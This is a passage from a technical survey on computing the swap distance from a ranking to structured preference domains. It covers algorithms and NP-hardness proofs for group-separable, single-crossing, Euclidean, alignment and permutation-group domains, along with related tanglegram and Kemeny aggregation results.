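For balanced trees, the algorithm adapts merge sort. At each node, it merges the left group's candidates with the right group's, each list already sorted in v's order, by repeatedly taking whichever front candidate v ranks higher. When that candidate comes from the right list, v ranks it above every candidate remaining in the left list, so the algorithm adds the number of remaining left candidates to a running total. The final total is the number of pairs that would be ordered differently from v if the left group came first. For the opposite order, that number is the product of the two group sizes minus the total.

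At the root of the balanced tree above, the lists are c1 c2 and c4 c3. The algorithm takes c1 and then c4, which adds 1 to the count because c2 is still in its list. It then takes c2 and c3. Putting {c1, c2} first therefore adds 1 to the distance, and putting it last adds 2 × 2 - 1 = 3. The merges on any one level of the tree handle at most m candidates in total, and there are about log2 m levels.

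Merging works on any binary tree, but its speed depends on the tree's shape. *Lower Bound Techniques in the Comparison-Query Model and Inversion Minimization on Trees* (Hu, van Melkebeek and Morgan, 2022) gives its running time as O(m) times the average depth of a leaf. On a caterpillar the average depth is about m/2, so merging takes O(m^2) time and the search tree is the better choice.

### An older problem in psychology and statistics

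Hu and colleagues credit the idea of choosing the order at each node separately to Richard Degerman, who in 1982 proposed a way to measure how well a hierarchical clustering agrees with a given order of the items. Their example is a clustering of eight body parts, based on a survey that asked people to sort the parts into classes. The clustering program drew the tree with its leaves in an arbitrary order, but reversing the order at a few nodes produces the head-to-toe ranking ear, cheek, mouth, chest, waist, thigh, knee, toe, so this ranking is at distance zero from the tree's domain.

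At a single binary node, min{ keep, reverse } is the statistic of the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether two samples come from the same distribution. The test ranks all the values together, counts the pairs in which the value from the first sample is larger and the pairs in which it is smaller, and takes the lower of the two counts. Here the samples are the two groups at the node, and the joint ranking is v. Each count depends only on the sum of one group's positions in v, a fact that Faliszewski and colleagues use to compute average distances exactly.

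Hu and colleagues also asked how many comparisons of the form "does v rank a above b?" an algorithm needs. For binary trees it needs at least log2(m!) - O(log m), almost as many as the log2(m!) needed to sort the candidates completely. This is because swapping two neighbours in v usually changes the distance. The swap changes both sums at a single node by one, in opposite directions, so the smaller sum changes too unless the two sums differed by exactly one and have traded values. Only a direct comparison of the two neighbours can detect the swap, so on a typical ranking the algorithm has to compare nearly every pair of neighbours.

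O(m log m) is therefore the best possible order of growth for an algorithm that uses only comparisons to get information about v. Faster methods may still be possible when v is given as a list of numbered positions. Chan and Pătrașcu's algorithm for comparing two rankings is fast because it uses such numbers.

### One-sided tanglegrams

Biologists meet the same problem when they compare evolutionary trees. A tanglegram shows two trees facing each other, with lines joining their matching leaves. *Drawing (Complete) Binary Tanglegrams* (Buchin, Buchin and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with two evolutionary trees for the lice of pocket gophers. Other tanglegrams compare parasites with their hosts, two versions of a software project, or two clusterings of the same data. The drawing is easier to read when few lines cross, and rotating the branches at a node changes the crossings without changing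 the tree.

Two lines in a tanglegram cross exactly when the two trees list the corresponding leaves in opposite orders, so the number of crossings is a swap distance. In a one-sided tanglegram, one tree has a fixed leaf order and only the other can rotate. If the rotating tree is binary, its possible leaf orders form the group-separable domain, and the fixed order corresponds to v. Minimising the crossings then means finding the group-separable ranking nearest to v.

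Researchers in this field improved the running time for binary trees several times, as Buchin and colleagues recount:

- Tim Dwyer and Falk Schreiber (2004) drew a whole series of trees on stacked planes and fitted each to the one before it in O(m^2 log m) time.
- Henning Fernau, Michael Kaufmann and Mathias Poths (2005) reduced the time to O(m log^2 m).
- Bansal and colleagues (2009) reached O(m log^2 m / log log m) with an algorithm for a more general problem, in which a leaf can have several lines.
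- Venkatachalam and colleagues (2010) reached O(m log m).

On any binary tree, O(m log^2 m) steps are enough. At each node, the method looks up every candidate of the smaller group in a search tree that holds the positions of the larger group, then inserts the smaller group into that tree. A candidate can be in the smaller group at most log2 m times, because each time the merged group is at least twice as large as the candidate's previous group. Each lookup or insertion takes O(log m) steps. On a caterpillar, the smaller group is always a single candidate, so the method becomes the O(m log m) algorithm described earlier.

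Venkatachalam and colleagues' result applies directly to voting. It means O(m log m) time is enough to compute the distance from a ranking to any binary group-separable domain, whereas Faliszewski and colleagues prove this bound only for caterpillars and balanced trees.

When both trees can rotate, finding the closest pair of rankings from the two group-separable domains is NP-hard. Whether two lines cross now depends on one node in each tree, so the nodes are no longer independent. Buchin and colleagues proved that the problem stays NP-hard when both trees are complete, meaning all leaves are equally far from the root. For complete trees, they also gave an O(m^3) algorithm that produces at most twice the minimum number of crossings.

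For binary trees in general, they showed that no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a constant approximation factor, assuming P ≠ NP and the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard certain constraint problems are to approximate.

The one-sided problem also becomes hard if a crossing of two whole bundles of lines counts as one crossing. Dobler and Nöllenburg (2023) proved in *Block Crossings in One-Sided Tanglegrams* that minimising these block crossings is NP-complete even when the rotating tree is binary and complete. In one of their drawings, two block crossings replace nine ordinary ones. A block crossing can reverse pairs that belong to many different nodes at once, so the total is no longer a sum of separate node costs.

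### Children in any order

The children of a binary node have only two possible orders, but when a node has three or more children, it matters which orders the tree permits. *Nearly Group-Separable Elections* (Faliszewski, Jabrocki and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of node. The children of a P node can take any order, those of a Q node can only be reversed, and those of an F node stay fixed. Group-separable trees have only Q nodes. The paper also shows that finding the best caterpillar or balanced tree for a whole election is NP-complete.

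If all m leaves of a tree hang from the root and the root is a Q node, the domain contains only one ranking and its reverse. If the root is a P node instead, the domain contains all m! rankings, so every distance is zero.

P nodes are easy in that extreme case, but they become difficult when their children are groups of candidates. Each pair of groups still has a cheaper order, but these preferences can form a cycle, just as majority preferences can. Suppose the groups X, Y and Z have three candidates each, and

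v = z1 x1 y1 y2 z2 x2 x3 y3 z3

In five of the nine pairs between X and Y, v ranks the X candidate higher. It also ranks Y above Z in five of nine pairs, and Z above X in five of nine. Choosing the order with fewer disagreements for each two groups would give 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 disagreements, but no arrangement puts X before Y, Y before Z and Z before X. The best arrangements, such as X Y Z, have 13.

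For a Q node with these three children in the order X, Y, Z, the algorithm compares the 13 disagreements of X Y Z with the 14 of Z Y X. A Q node with a hundred children also needs only one comparison. A P node with k children has k! possible orders, and because of the cycles, an algorithm cannot choose the order of each pair of groups separately.

In *Reordering a Tree According to an Order on Its Leaves*, Bulteau, Gambette and Seminck (2022) proved that the problem is NP-complete when nodes may have any number of children that can be reordered freely, a question Fernau, Kaufmann and Poths had left open in 2010. Bulteau and colleagues wanted, among other things, to check whether clusterings of literary works agree with the order in which the works were published, and they tested their methods on trees of works by French authors.

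Hu and colleagues give a short proof of hardness based on the feedback arc set problem. Given a set of points joined by arrows, the task is to arrange the points in a line so that as few arrows as possible point backwards. Richard Karp proved in 1972 that this problem is NP-hard.

The reduction represents each point as a group of candidates. The groups are the children of a root and can appear in any order. The candidates within each group can also appear in any order, so they can keep their order from v and add nothing to the distance. For every arrow from point p to point q, the reduction adds two candidates to p's group and two to q's group. It places one new p candidate directly above one new q candidate at the top of v, and the other two in the same order at the bottom, with all the earlier candidates in between.

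If p's group comes before q's, the only disagreement among the four candidates is that v ranks the upper q candidate above the lower p candidate. If q's group comes first, there are three disagreements. So each arrow adds one disagreement if it points forwards and three if it points backwards.

Candidates from different arrows do not affect the choice. When an arrow adds two candidates to a group, one is above all the earlier candidates in v and the other is below them. Whichever way round this group and another group are placed, exactly one of the two new candidates disagrees with v about any given earlier candidate in the other group. The distance from v to the domain is therefore

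a fixed number + number of arrows + 2 × (smallest possible number of backward arrows)

and a polynomial-time algorithm for the distance would also solve the feedback arc set problem. The tree in this proof has only two levels below the root, so the difficulty comes from the number of children and not from the depth of the tree.

When every P node has few children, an exact solution is still practical. Hu and colleagues use a dynamic program over sets of groups. For a set S of groups at a node, let Cost(S) be the smallest number of disagreements between different groups in S, and let X(j, s) be the number of pairs that disagree with v if group j comes before group s. Then

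Cost(S) = min over s in S of { Cost(S without s) + sum of X(j, s) over the other groups j in S }

where s is the group placed last. A node with k children has 2^k such sets. For k = 20 this is about a million, compared with 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders. The running time is polynomial in m for any fixed limit on the number of children, but it grows exponentially with that limit.

For P nodes with many children, Hu and colleagues point to approximation algorithms for the feedback arc set problem. These algorithms run in polynomial time and give a result at most O(log k log log k) times the true distance, where k is the largest number of children. If all the groups at each node have the same size, a polynomial-time algorithm can come within any chosen percentage of the minimum, because every two groups then have the same number of pairs between them.

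## The nearest ranking in single-crossing and Euclidean domains

A single-crossing domain is small enough for an algorithm to compare v with every member, which takes O(m^3 √(log m)) time. Estimating a domain's average distance means repeating this for thousands of random rankings. Most of the work is the same each time, so Faliszewski and colleagues do the shared part once, in advance.

### Walking along a list

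Preprocessing starts by sorting the domain's members into single-crossing order. In a maximal domain, each step in this order swaps exactly one pair of neighbouring candidates, and the algorithm records that pair. Binary search finds the step where a given pair swaps, so finding the steps for all pairs takes O(m^2 log m) time. Sorting takes longer, O(m^3 √(log m)), which is about the time needed to compare one input ranking in full with every member of the domain.

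For each input ranking v, the algorithm records every candidate's position in v and computes the distance to the first ranking on the list from scratch. Each later ranking changes the order of only one pair, so the distance falls by 1 if the new order agrees with v and rises by 1 otherwise. For v = c1 c4 c2 c3 and the single-crossing domain with seven rankings introduced earlier, the distances are as follows.

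| Ranking | Pair just swapped | Change | Distance from v |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1 c2 c3 c4 | – | – | 2 |
| c2 c1 c3 c4 | c1, c2 | +1 | 3 |
| c2 c3 c1 c4 | c1, c3 | +1 | 4 |
| c2 c3 c4 c1 | c1, c4 | +1 | 5 |
| c3 c2 c4 c1 | c2, c3 | +1 | 6 |
| c3 c4 c2 c1 | c2, c4 | -1 | 5 |
| c4 c3 c2 c1 | c3, c4 | -1 | 4 |

The distance from v to the domain is 2. The first and last distances add up to 6 because the last ranking is the reverse of the first, so v disagrees with exactly one of them on each of the six pairs.

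Each step compares only two positions in v, so the algorithm takes O(m^2) time per ranking. With 20 candidates, it makes one full comparison and 190 single-pair checks instead of 191 full comparisons. If the domain is not maximal, one step may reverse several pairs, and the algorithm makes one update for each. No pair changes order twice, so the time is still O(m^2).

One-dimensional Euclidean domains are easier to prepare, because sorting the midpoints between candidates gives the list directly.

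### From a list to a tree

In the plane, voters can move in any direction, so the rankings no longer form a single line. *Perpendicular dissections of space* (2010) explains that each region between the candidates' boundaries has its own ranking. When a voter crosses the boundary between two candidates, only the order of those two changes. They are next to each other in the ranking because they are equally far from the crossing point and, except where boundaries meet, no other candidate is at that distance.

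Faliszewski and colleagues therefore build a graph whose nodes are the domain's rankings and whose edges join rankings that are one swap apart. The graph is connected because any two regions can be joined by a line that crosses one boundary at a time. A depth-first search, which keeps moving to unvisited neighbours and backs up when there are none left, then builds a spanning tree. Every ranking in the tree except the first has one parent, from which it differs by a single recorded swap.

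The rest works as it does on a list. The algorithm computes the distance from v to the first ranking in full, then gets every other distance by adding 1 to the parent's distance or subtracting 1 from it. In d dimensions there are O(m^(2d)) rankings, so this takes O(m^(2d)) time for each input ranking.

To build the graph, the algorithm stores the rankings in a prefix tree, where rankings that begin the same way share a path. Looking up a ranking then takes O(m) steps. For each of the O(m^(2d)) rankings, the algorithm tries all m-1 swaps of neighbours and looks up the result. This takes O(m^(2d+2)) time, not including the time to find the domain's rankings.

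### The cost of a third dimension

I. J. Good and Nicolaus Tideman worked out in 1977 how many rankings a Euclidean domain can have. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) gives the number as a recursion:

Q(m, d) = Q(m-1, d) + (m-1) × Q(m-1, d-1)

where Q(1, d) = Q(m, 0) = 1. The second term counts the regions that the last candidate adds. This candidate forms a new boundary with each of the m-1 others. The other boundaries cut each new one into Q(m-1, d-1) pieces, and every piece splits a region in two. For example, three candidates in the plane allow all 6 rankings, and a fourth adds 3 × 4 = 12, so four candidates in the plane allow at most 18 of the 24 rankings.

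| Candidates | On a line | In the plane | In three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46 | 916 | 10,366 |
| 20 | 191 | 17,006 | 937,556 |
| 50 | 1,226 | 731,326 | 282,848,826 |
| 100 | 4,951 | 12,092,026 | 19,422,155,776 |

For large m, the number grows like m^(2d)/(2^d d!). Doubling the number of candidates multiplies it by about 4 on a line, 16 in the plane and 64 in three dimensions.

With 20 candidates in three dimensions, a sample of 1,000 input rankings needs about 940 million updates, and building the graph takes another 18 million lookups. Faliszewski and colleagues, who repeated each estimate ten times, left this case out of their results because of the computation time. The single-peaked domain for 20 candidates has 524,288 members, more than half as many as the three-dimensional domain, but its dynamic program needs a table of only 210 entries. With 100 candidates in three dimensions,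 just storing the rankings at one byte per candidate would take almost two terabytes.

### Many different single-crossing domains

All single-peaked domains with the same number of candidates are identical except for the candidates' names, so they have the same outer diversity. This is not true of maximal single-crossing domains. The seven-ranking domain above has an outer diversity of 0.611, but the following one, also with four candidates, has 0.597:

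c1 c2 c3 c4, c2 c1 c3 c4, c2 c1 c4 c3, c2 c4 c1 c3, c4 c2 c1 c3, c4 c2 c3 c1, c4 c3 c2 c1.

Richard Stanley found a formula for the number of such lists that lead from c1 c2 ... cm to its reverse:

(m(m-1)/2)! / (1^(m-1) × 3^(m-2) × 5^(m-3) × ... × (2m-3)^1)

This gives 16 lists for four candidates, 768 for five, 292,864 for six and about 1.1 billion for seven. Studies of single-crossing domains therefore also draw the domain at random.

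Szufa, Boehmer and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing a Map of Elections*, use a fast sampler that they call "quite ad hoc". It starts with the ranking c1 c2 ... cm and repeatedly picks a random candidate. If the candidate directly above has a lower number, the sampler swaps the two and adds the new ranking to the domain. It stops when it reaches the reverse ranking, and then shuffles the candidates' names. The sampler produces the rankings in order, so they don't need sorting.

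The lists are not all equally likely, even though the sampler chooses uniformly among the available swaps at each step. Along the first seven-ranking list, the numbers of available swaps are 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1, so the sampler produces it with probability 1/24 instead of 1/16. The same domain corresponds to a second list, which we get by reading the first one backwards and renaming the candidates. That list has probability 1/12. Together they have probability 1/8, the same as if all 16 lists were equally likely. The bias cancels in this way for every domain with four candidates.

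This no longer holds with five candidates. One example is the list in which c1 first moves to the bottom one place at a time, then c2 moves to just above it, and so on. The two lists for this list's domain have probabilities 1/2592 and 1/288. Their sum is about one and a half times the 2/768 they would have if all 768 lists were equally likely.

### Sampling uniformly

In their paper on Condorcet domains, Faliszewski and colleagues give a sampler that makes every maximal single-crossing domain equally likely. It builds a graph of all m! rankings, with an arrow for each swap that moves further from c1 c2 ... cm. Working back from the reverse ranking, it computes the number f(u) of paths from each ranking u to the reverse ranking by adding up f(w) for every ranking w one arrow ahead of u. To draw a domain, the sampler starts at c1 c2 ... cm and moves from u to a next ranking w with probability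 f(w)/f(u). The product of these fractions along any path cancels to 1 divided by the total number of paths, so all paths are equally likely.

With four candidates, 5 of the 16 paths begin by swapping the top two candidates, 6 the middle two and 5 the bottom two. The uniform sampler makes these first moves with probabilities 5/16, 6/16 and 5/16, while the fast sampler gives each a probability of 1/3.

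The preprocessing takes O(m × m!) time, and each draw then takes O(m^3). With nine candidates, the graph has 362,880 rankings, which is manageable, but with 20 it would have 2.4 × 10^18.

Faliszewski and colleagues compared the two samplers for six to nine candidates, drawing 1,000 domains from each and computing every outer diversity exactly. They also covered three to five candidates, but there are fewer than 1,000 domains in those cases, so they generated all of them, and the results don't test the samplers. The two distributions of outer diversity were nearly identical. In a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions was about 0 and the p-value was about 1.

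The results match closely partly because outer diversity varies little among these domains. In the earlier experiments with eight candidates, ten sampled single-crossing domains had an average outer diversity of 0.368, with a standard deviation of at most 0.005, so a biased choice of domain can shift the results only slightly. Large differences are also impossible with very many candidates, because the outer diversity of every single-crossing domain approaches zero as the number of candidates grows.

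The match may not extend to other properties. *The oriented swap process* (Angel, Holroyd and Romik, 2009) studies the fast sampler's swapping rule as a random process and finds that, for large m, it behaves "quite differently" from a uniform choice of list. Even with nine candidates, the first swap involves the top two in 12.5% of the fast sampler's lists but 8.7% of all lists.

Faliszewski and colleagues consider uniform sampling infeasible for larger domains, but this is true only of their own method. Mathematicians study the same lists under the name of sorting networks, and Angel, Holroyd and colleagues (2006), in *Random Sorting Networks*, describe an efficient uniform sampler based on older results. They used it to draw a list for 10,000 elements. It works with a staircase of boxes that has m-1 boxes in the top row, m-2 in the next and so on, one box for each swap:

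- **Filling the staircase.** Start in a random box and keep jumping to a random box further right in the same row or further down in the same column, until there is none left to jump to. Write the largest number, m(m-1)/2, in that box and set the box aside. Do the same for the next largest number, and continue until every box is full. Curtis Greene, Albert Nijenhuis and Herbert Wilf proved that this makes all fillings in which the numbers increase along rows and down columns equally likely.
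- **Reading off the swaps.** Find the largest number. Its column gives the position of the last swap, with column 1 for the top two candidates. Remove the number and move the larger of its neighbours above and to the left into the gap. Repeat this for each new gap until the top-left box is empty, then write a number there that is smaller than all the others. The largest number now gives the swap before that, and so on back to the first.

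Paul Edelman and Curtis Greene proved that each filling gives a different list and that every list comes from some filling. Each part takes m(m-1)/2 rounds with fewer than m jumps or moves per round, so a draw takes O(m^3) time and does not require building a graph of all m! rankings.

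## Domains where finding the nearest ranking is NP-hard

Some domains are too large to search and have no structure that would make a search unnecessary, even though their rules are short and checking whether a ranking satisfies them is easy.

### Four blocks in the same order

Faliszewski and colleagues give the 4-alignment domain as an example. It has 4m candidates in four blocks of m. Every admissible ranking puts the first block on top, followed by the second, third and fourth, and orders the candidates in the same way within each block. If every block has candidates a, b and c, one member of the domain is

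b1 a1 c1 b2 a2 c2 b3 a3 c3 b4 a4 c4

The common order, here b a c, determines the whole ranking, so the domain has m! members.

Take any four rankings v1, v2, v3 and v4 of the same m candidates, and write them one after another to form a ranking v of all 4m. Let u be the common order of some member of the domain. Two candidates from different blocks are in the same order in v and in that member, so they add nothing to the distance. The pairs inside the first block add swap(v1, u), and the other blocks add their own distances to u. Therefore

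swap(D, v) = min over all u of { swap(v1, u) + swap(v2, u) + swap(v3, u) + swap(v4, u) }

The right-hand side is the Kemeny score of the four rankings, which is the smallest possible total swap distance between a single ranking and all four. John Kemeny proposed in 1959 that a group should adopt the ranking that achieves this minimum.

For example, if the four rankings are a b c, b c a, c a b and a b c, the best common order is a b c. It matches the first and last rankings and is two swaps from each of the other two, so v is four swaps from the domain. If each block could have its own order, the distance would be zero.

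The same calculation covers rankings in which the blocks are mixed up. All members of the domain agree on the order of any two candidates from different blocks, so these pairs add a fixed number to the distance, and the rest of the distance is again a Kemeny score. Finding the nearest ranking in this domain is therefore exactly as hard as computing Kemeny scores for four voters.

### Why four voters are enough

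John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved in 1989 that computing the Kemeny score is NP-hard when the number of voters is unlimited. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proved in 2001 that it is NP-hard even with four voters, and Biedl, Brandenburg and Deng corrected a minor error in that proof in 2009.

The proof starts from the feedback arc set problem, the task of ordering points to minimise the number of backward arrows. *High-Multiplicity Election Problems* (2016) describes the first step, which replaces every arrow from x to y with two arrows, x → e and e → y, where e is a new point. This does not change the smallest possible number of backward arrows. If x comes before y, e can go between them and both new arrows point forwards. If y comes before x, at least one new arrow must point backwards, and placing e right after x ensures that only one does.

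Every point, old or new, becomes a candidate. Four rankings can then express the arrows:

- The first ranking lists x1 and the midpoints of its outgoing arrows, then x2 and the midpoints of its outgoing arrows, and so on.
- The second lists these groups in the opposite order and also reverses the midpoints within each group, but keeps each x above its midpoints.
- The third lists the midpoints of the arrows entering x1, then x1 itself, then the midpoints of the arrows entering x2, then x2, and so on.
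- The fourth reverses the groups of the third and the midpoints within them, but keeps each x below its midpoints.

For each arrow x → e, the first two voters rank x above e and the other two disagree with each other, so three of the four voters rank x above e. Similarly, for each arrow e → y, the last two voters rank e above y and the first two disagree, so three of the four rank e above y. The voters split two against two on every other pair of candidates.

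A common ranking disagrees with two voters on every tied pair, whatever order it chooses. On an arrow, it disagrees with one voter if the arrow points forwards and three if it points backwards. With n original points and r original arrows, the Kemeny score is therefore

(n + r)(n + r - 1) - 2r + 2 × (smallest possible number of backward arrows)

For three points whose arrows form a cycle, this is 30 - 6 + 2 = 26. A fast way to compute distances to the 4-alignment domain would give the Kemeny score, and so solve the feedback arc set problem.

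This proof depends on the ties. If at least three of the four voters agree on every pair, the majority preferences cannot form a cycle. At most one voter would oppose each of the three preferences in a cycle, so at least one of the four would hold all three, which no ranking allows. Ordering every pair by majority then gives the nearest common order directly. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (Madarasi, 2026) shows that the problem is NP-complete once some pairs may split evenly.

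With an odd number of voters, no pair can be tied, and the three-voter case stayed open for 25 years. *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026) proved that this case is also NP-complete, using a reduction found by the AI model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. Madarasi independently proved the same result.

Peters's reduction starts from Max Cut, the problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two sides so that as many edges as possible run between them. Each vertex becomes six large groups of candidates, A to F. The majority prefers earlier groups to later ones, except that it prefers D to A, E to B and F to C. The orders A B C D E F and D A E B F C represent the two sides, and each contradicts the majority on exactly three pairs of groups. Each edge adds two more candidates, which cause fewer disagreements if the edge's endpoints are on different sides.

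It follows that the problem is already hard for an alignment domain with three blocks. With two blocks it is easy, because copying the order of either block to the other gives a nearest ranking. By the triangle inequality, the total distance from any common order to v1 and v2 is at least swap(v1, v2), and copying achieves this bound.

### Single-peaked on a graph

On a graph, as on a tree, a ranking is single-peaked if its top t candidates are connected for every t. The hardness result for trees already implies that no polynomial-time algorithm works for all graphs, unless P = NP. In the proof for trees, the hard part is deciding how to interleave many chains. In Faliszewski and colleagues' proof for graphs with cycles, it is deciding which candidates to move up.

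Their reduction starts from Set Cover. Given n elements, m sets of elements and a number k, the question is whether some k of the sets together contain every element. In this proof m is the number of sets, not candidates, and we can assume that n is at least 3 and m is larger than k. The graph has the following vertices, each of which is a candidate:

- path candidates p0, p1, p2 and so on up to number n^2 m^2, joined in a line
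- one set candidate for each set, joined to p0
- m element candidates for each element, joined in a line whose first candidate also has an edge to the set candidate of every set containing the element

The input ranking v starts with p0. Next come all the element candidates, one line after another, each beginning with its first candidate. The n^2 m^2 remaining path candidates follow in order, and the set candidates are at the bottom. The question is whether v is within

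(k+1) n^2 m^2 - 1

swaps of a ranking that is single-peaked on the graph.

The ranking v breaks the rule in second place, because the first element candidate has no edge to p0. p0 connects to an element only through a set that contains it, and all the set candidates are at the bottom of v. Moving one of them up to second place takes it past n^2 m^2 path candidates, nm element candidates and possibly a few other set candidates, so each chosen set requires slightly more than n^2 m^2 swaps.

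Suppose k sets cover all the elements. Moving their candidates to just below p0 takes at most

k n^2 m^2 + knm + km

swaps. The last two terms together are less than n^2 m^2, so the total is within the limit. The result is single-peaked on the graph: the chosen sets are next to p0, every element's line is connected to one of them, and the remaining path and set candidates connect to p0 as they appear.

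Now suppose no k sets cover all the elements, and take any ranking u that is single-peaked on the graph. Let c be the candidate that u ranks lowest among the first candidates of the n element lines. The candidates from the top of u down to c must be connected. They include the first candidate of every line, and these first candidates can connect to each other only through set candidates. The sets ranked above c therefore cover every element, so there are at least k+1 of them. The other m-1 candidates in c's line must come below c, because c is their only link to the rest of the graph.

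Each path candidate p other than p0 now produces at least k+1 disagreements between u and v:

- If u ranks p below c, then p is also below at least k+1 set candidates, all of which v ranks below p.
- If u ranks p above c, then p is also above all m candidates in c's line, which v ranks above p. Since m is larger than k, this is again at least k+1 disagreements.

There are n^2 m^2 such path candidates, so the distance is at least (k+1) n^2 m^2, which is over the limit. Each element line needs m candidates for the second case. If an element had only one candidate, moving the long path above it would take one swap per path candidate and would avoid the larger number of swaps needed to move several sets past the path.

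For example, take the elements 1, 2 and 3 and the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3}. Then n^2 m^2 is 81, and the graph has 94 candidates. The first two sets cover all three elements, and moving each of them up past 81 path candidates and 9 element candidates takes 180 swaps in total, which is within the limit of 242 for k = 2. For k = 1, the graph and v are the same, but the limit is 161. No single set contains all three elements, so every single-peaked ranking is at least 162 swaps from v.

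If some cover leaves out at least one set, the size of the smallest cover is the distance divided by n^2 m^2, rounded down. The reduction relies on cycles in the graph. If an element belongs to two sets, the two routes from p0 to it form a cycle. If no element belonged to two sets, the graph would be a tree, but Set Cover would be trivial because every nonempty set would be needed.

### Domains generated by a few rankings

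The 4-alignment domain is also a permutation group. If we number the candidates, each ranking describes a way to rearrange the list 1, 2, 3 and so on. Carrying out two rearrangements in a row gives another rearrangement. A domain is a permutation group if combining any two of its members in this way always gives a member of the domain.

A very large subgroup can have a short description, because a few of its members, called generators, produce all the others. Two generators are enough for the 4-alignment domain. One swaps the top two candidates in every block, and the other moves each block's top candidate to the bottom of that block. Repeating and combining these moves gives every common order.

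Given the generators, an algorithm can check in polynomial time whether a ranking belongs to the subgroup, that is, whether its distance is zero. Buchheim, Cameron and Wu (2006) proved in *On the Subgroup Distance Problem* that deciding whether the distance is at most K is NP-complete for swap distance and several other measures. The problem remains NP-complete even if the subgroup is abelian of exponent two, meaning that the order in which members are combined makes no difference and applying any member twice changes nothing.

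The proof uses MAX-2-SAT, an NP-hard problem about true-or-false variables. Each of q clauses names two conditions, such as "x is true or y is false", and the task is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. Each clause becomes six neighbouring candidates, a1 to a6, which v ranks in the order a2 a1 a4 a3 a6 a5. Each variable has one generator for "true" and one for "false". A generator that meets the first condition of a clause swaps a1 with a2 and a3 with a4. A generator that meets the second condition swaps a1 with a2 and a5 with a6.

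| Conditions met | Resulting order | Swaps from v |
|---|---|---|
| First only | a2 a1 a4 a3 a5 a6 | 1 |
| Second only | a2 a1 a3 a4 a6 a5 | 1 |
| Both | a1 a2 a4 a3 a6 a5 | 1 |
| Neither | a1 a2 a3 a4 a5 a6 | 3 |

If both conditions hold, a1 and a2 swap twice and return to their starting order. The cost is therefore 1 for every satisfied clause, whether one or both of its conditions hold, and 3 for every unsatisfied clause.

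The proof also has to make sure that each variable gets exactly one truth value. For each variable, it adds 3q+1 neighbouring pairs of candidates, all in swapped order in v, and both of the variable's generators swap all of them. Using exactly one generator matches v on these pairs. Using both or neither leaves all the pairs unswapped, which costs 3q+1, more than all the clauses together can cost. The nearest ranking therefore corresponds to an assignment of truth values, and its distance from v is

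3q - 2 × (largest possible number of satisfied clauses)

The problem can be solved in polynomial time if K is a fixed constant. At most m^K rankings of m candidates are within K swaps of v, so an algorithm can generate them all and check whether each is in the subgroup. The exponent makes this impractical unless v is very close to the subgroup.

Rosowski (2025) proved in *On the Subgroup Distance Problem in Cyclic Permutation Groups* that the problem is NP-complete even for groups with one generator. These cyclic groups consist of a single rearrangement repeated any number of times. Like a single-crossing domain, a cyclic group has a natural list of its members, but the list can be exponentially long. For example, a generator that rotates separate sets of 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 candidates produces 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 15,015 rankings of only 39 candidates.

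The main idea is easiest to see in Rosowski's proof for the Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two rankings differ. The proof encodes the truth values of all variables in one number z, the number of repetitions. It assigns each variable a different odd prime. The variable is true if dividing z by its prime leaves remainder 1, and false if it leaves remainder 0. By the Chinese remainder theorem, every combination of these remainders occurs for some z.

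Suppose a clause requires at least one of three variables to be true, and their primes are 3, 5 and 7. Seven of the eight combinations of truth values satisfy the clause, and each corresponds to one remainder when z is divided by 105. For instance, a remainder of 1 means that all three variables are true, and 70 means that only the first is. The proof uses seven groups of 105 candidates and rotates each group in v by a different one of these seven remainders. Repeating the generator z times rotates all seven groups by the same amount. The result matches v completely in one group if z satisfies the clause, and matches it nowhere in the seven groups otherwise. Further groups of candidates penalise remainders other than 0 and 1.

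Some subgroups are easy, however, such as the balanced group-separable domain when the number of candidates is a power of two.

### What separates easy domains from hard ones

The size of a domain does not determine how hard it is to find the nearest ranking. The star domain with 40 candidates has about 4 × 10^46 members, but computing the distance to it takes a single subtraction. A MAX-2-SAT instance with 10 variables and 20 clauses produces a subgroup of at most 4^10 (about a million) rankings of 1,340 candidates. The single-peaked domain for 1,340 candidates has 2^1339 members, yet there is a fast algorithm for single-peaked domains with any number of candidates, and none for the subgroups from MAX-2-SAT unless P = NP.

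Adding rankings to a domain can make the problem easier. In the MAX-2-SAT subgroup, each generator swaps many neighbouring pairs at once. If every pair could be swapped separately, the domain would be much larger, but an algorithm could find the nearest ranking by copying each pair's order from v.

The difficulty of finding the nearest ranking depends on how much the choices that produce a ranking affect each other. These choices are independent in a binary group-separable domain, while in a single-peaked domain they interact only through the set of candidates already placed.

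The recurrence for trees in fact works on any graph, and a similar one computes Kemeny scores by building the common order one candidate at a time. Such algorithms differ mainly in how many sets of candidates they have to consider:

| Domain with 400 candidates | Sets to consider | Number of sets |
|---|---|---|
| Single-peaked on an axis | Intervals | 80,200 |
| Single-peaked on a circle | Arcs, except the full circle | 159,600 |
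| 4-alignment, 100 per block | All subsets of 100 candidates | about 1.3 × 10^30 |
| Single-peaked on a star | Connected sets | about 1.3 × 10^120 |

For the 4-alignment domain, this is still much faster than trying every common order. Faliszewski and colleagues report that the best such method for Kemeny scores runs in 2^m times a polynomial.

In each hard domain, one choice affects the cost of many pairs of candidates, and those costs also depend on other choices. In the 4-alignment domain, a majority of the four blocks could settle any single pair, but the results for different pairs may form a cycle, as they can at tree nodes whose children can take any order. In the Set Cover graph, moving up one set candidate connects several elements, some of which may already be connected through another set. In the MAX-2-SAT subgroup, a variable's truth value affects every clause that contains it,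 and each clause's cost depends on two variables.

This explains the known cases, but it is not a reliable test for new ones. The nearest ranking in the star domain is easy to find, even though the domain has a very large number of connected sets. The two-block alignment domain also links all its choices through one common order, yet copying a block still finds the nearest ranking.

### The ranking farthest from a domain

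If a domain is a list of four rankings, four comparisons are enough to find the one nearest to v. Faliszewski and colleagues study the opposite problem, finding a ranking as far as possible from every ranking in the list. They prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some ranking is at least t swaps from all of them, even when the list has only four members.

Their proof rests on reversing a ranking. Let x' be the reverse of x. Any ranking u agrees with exactly one of x and x' on each pair of candidates, so

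swap(u, x) + swap(u, x') = m(m-1)/2

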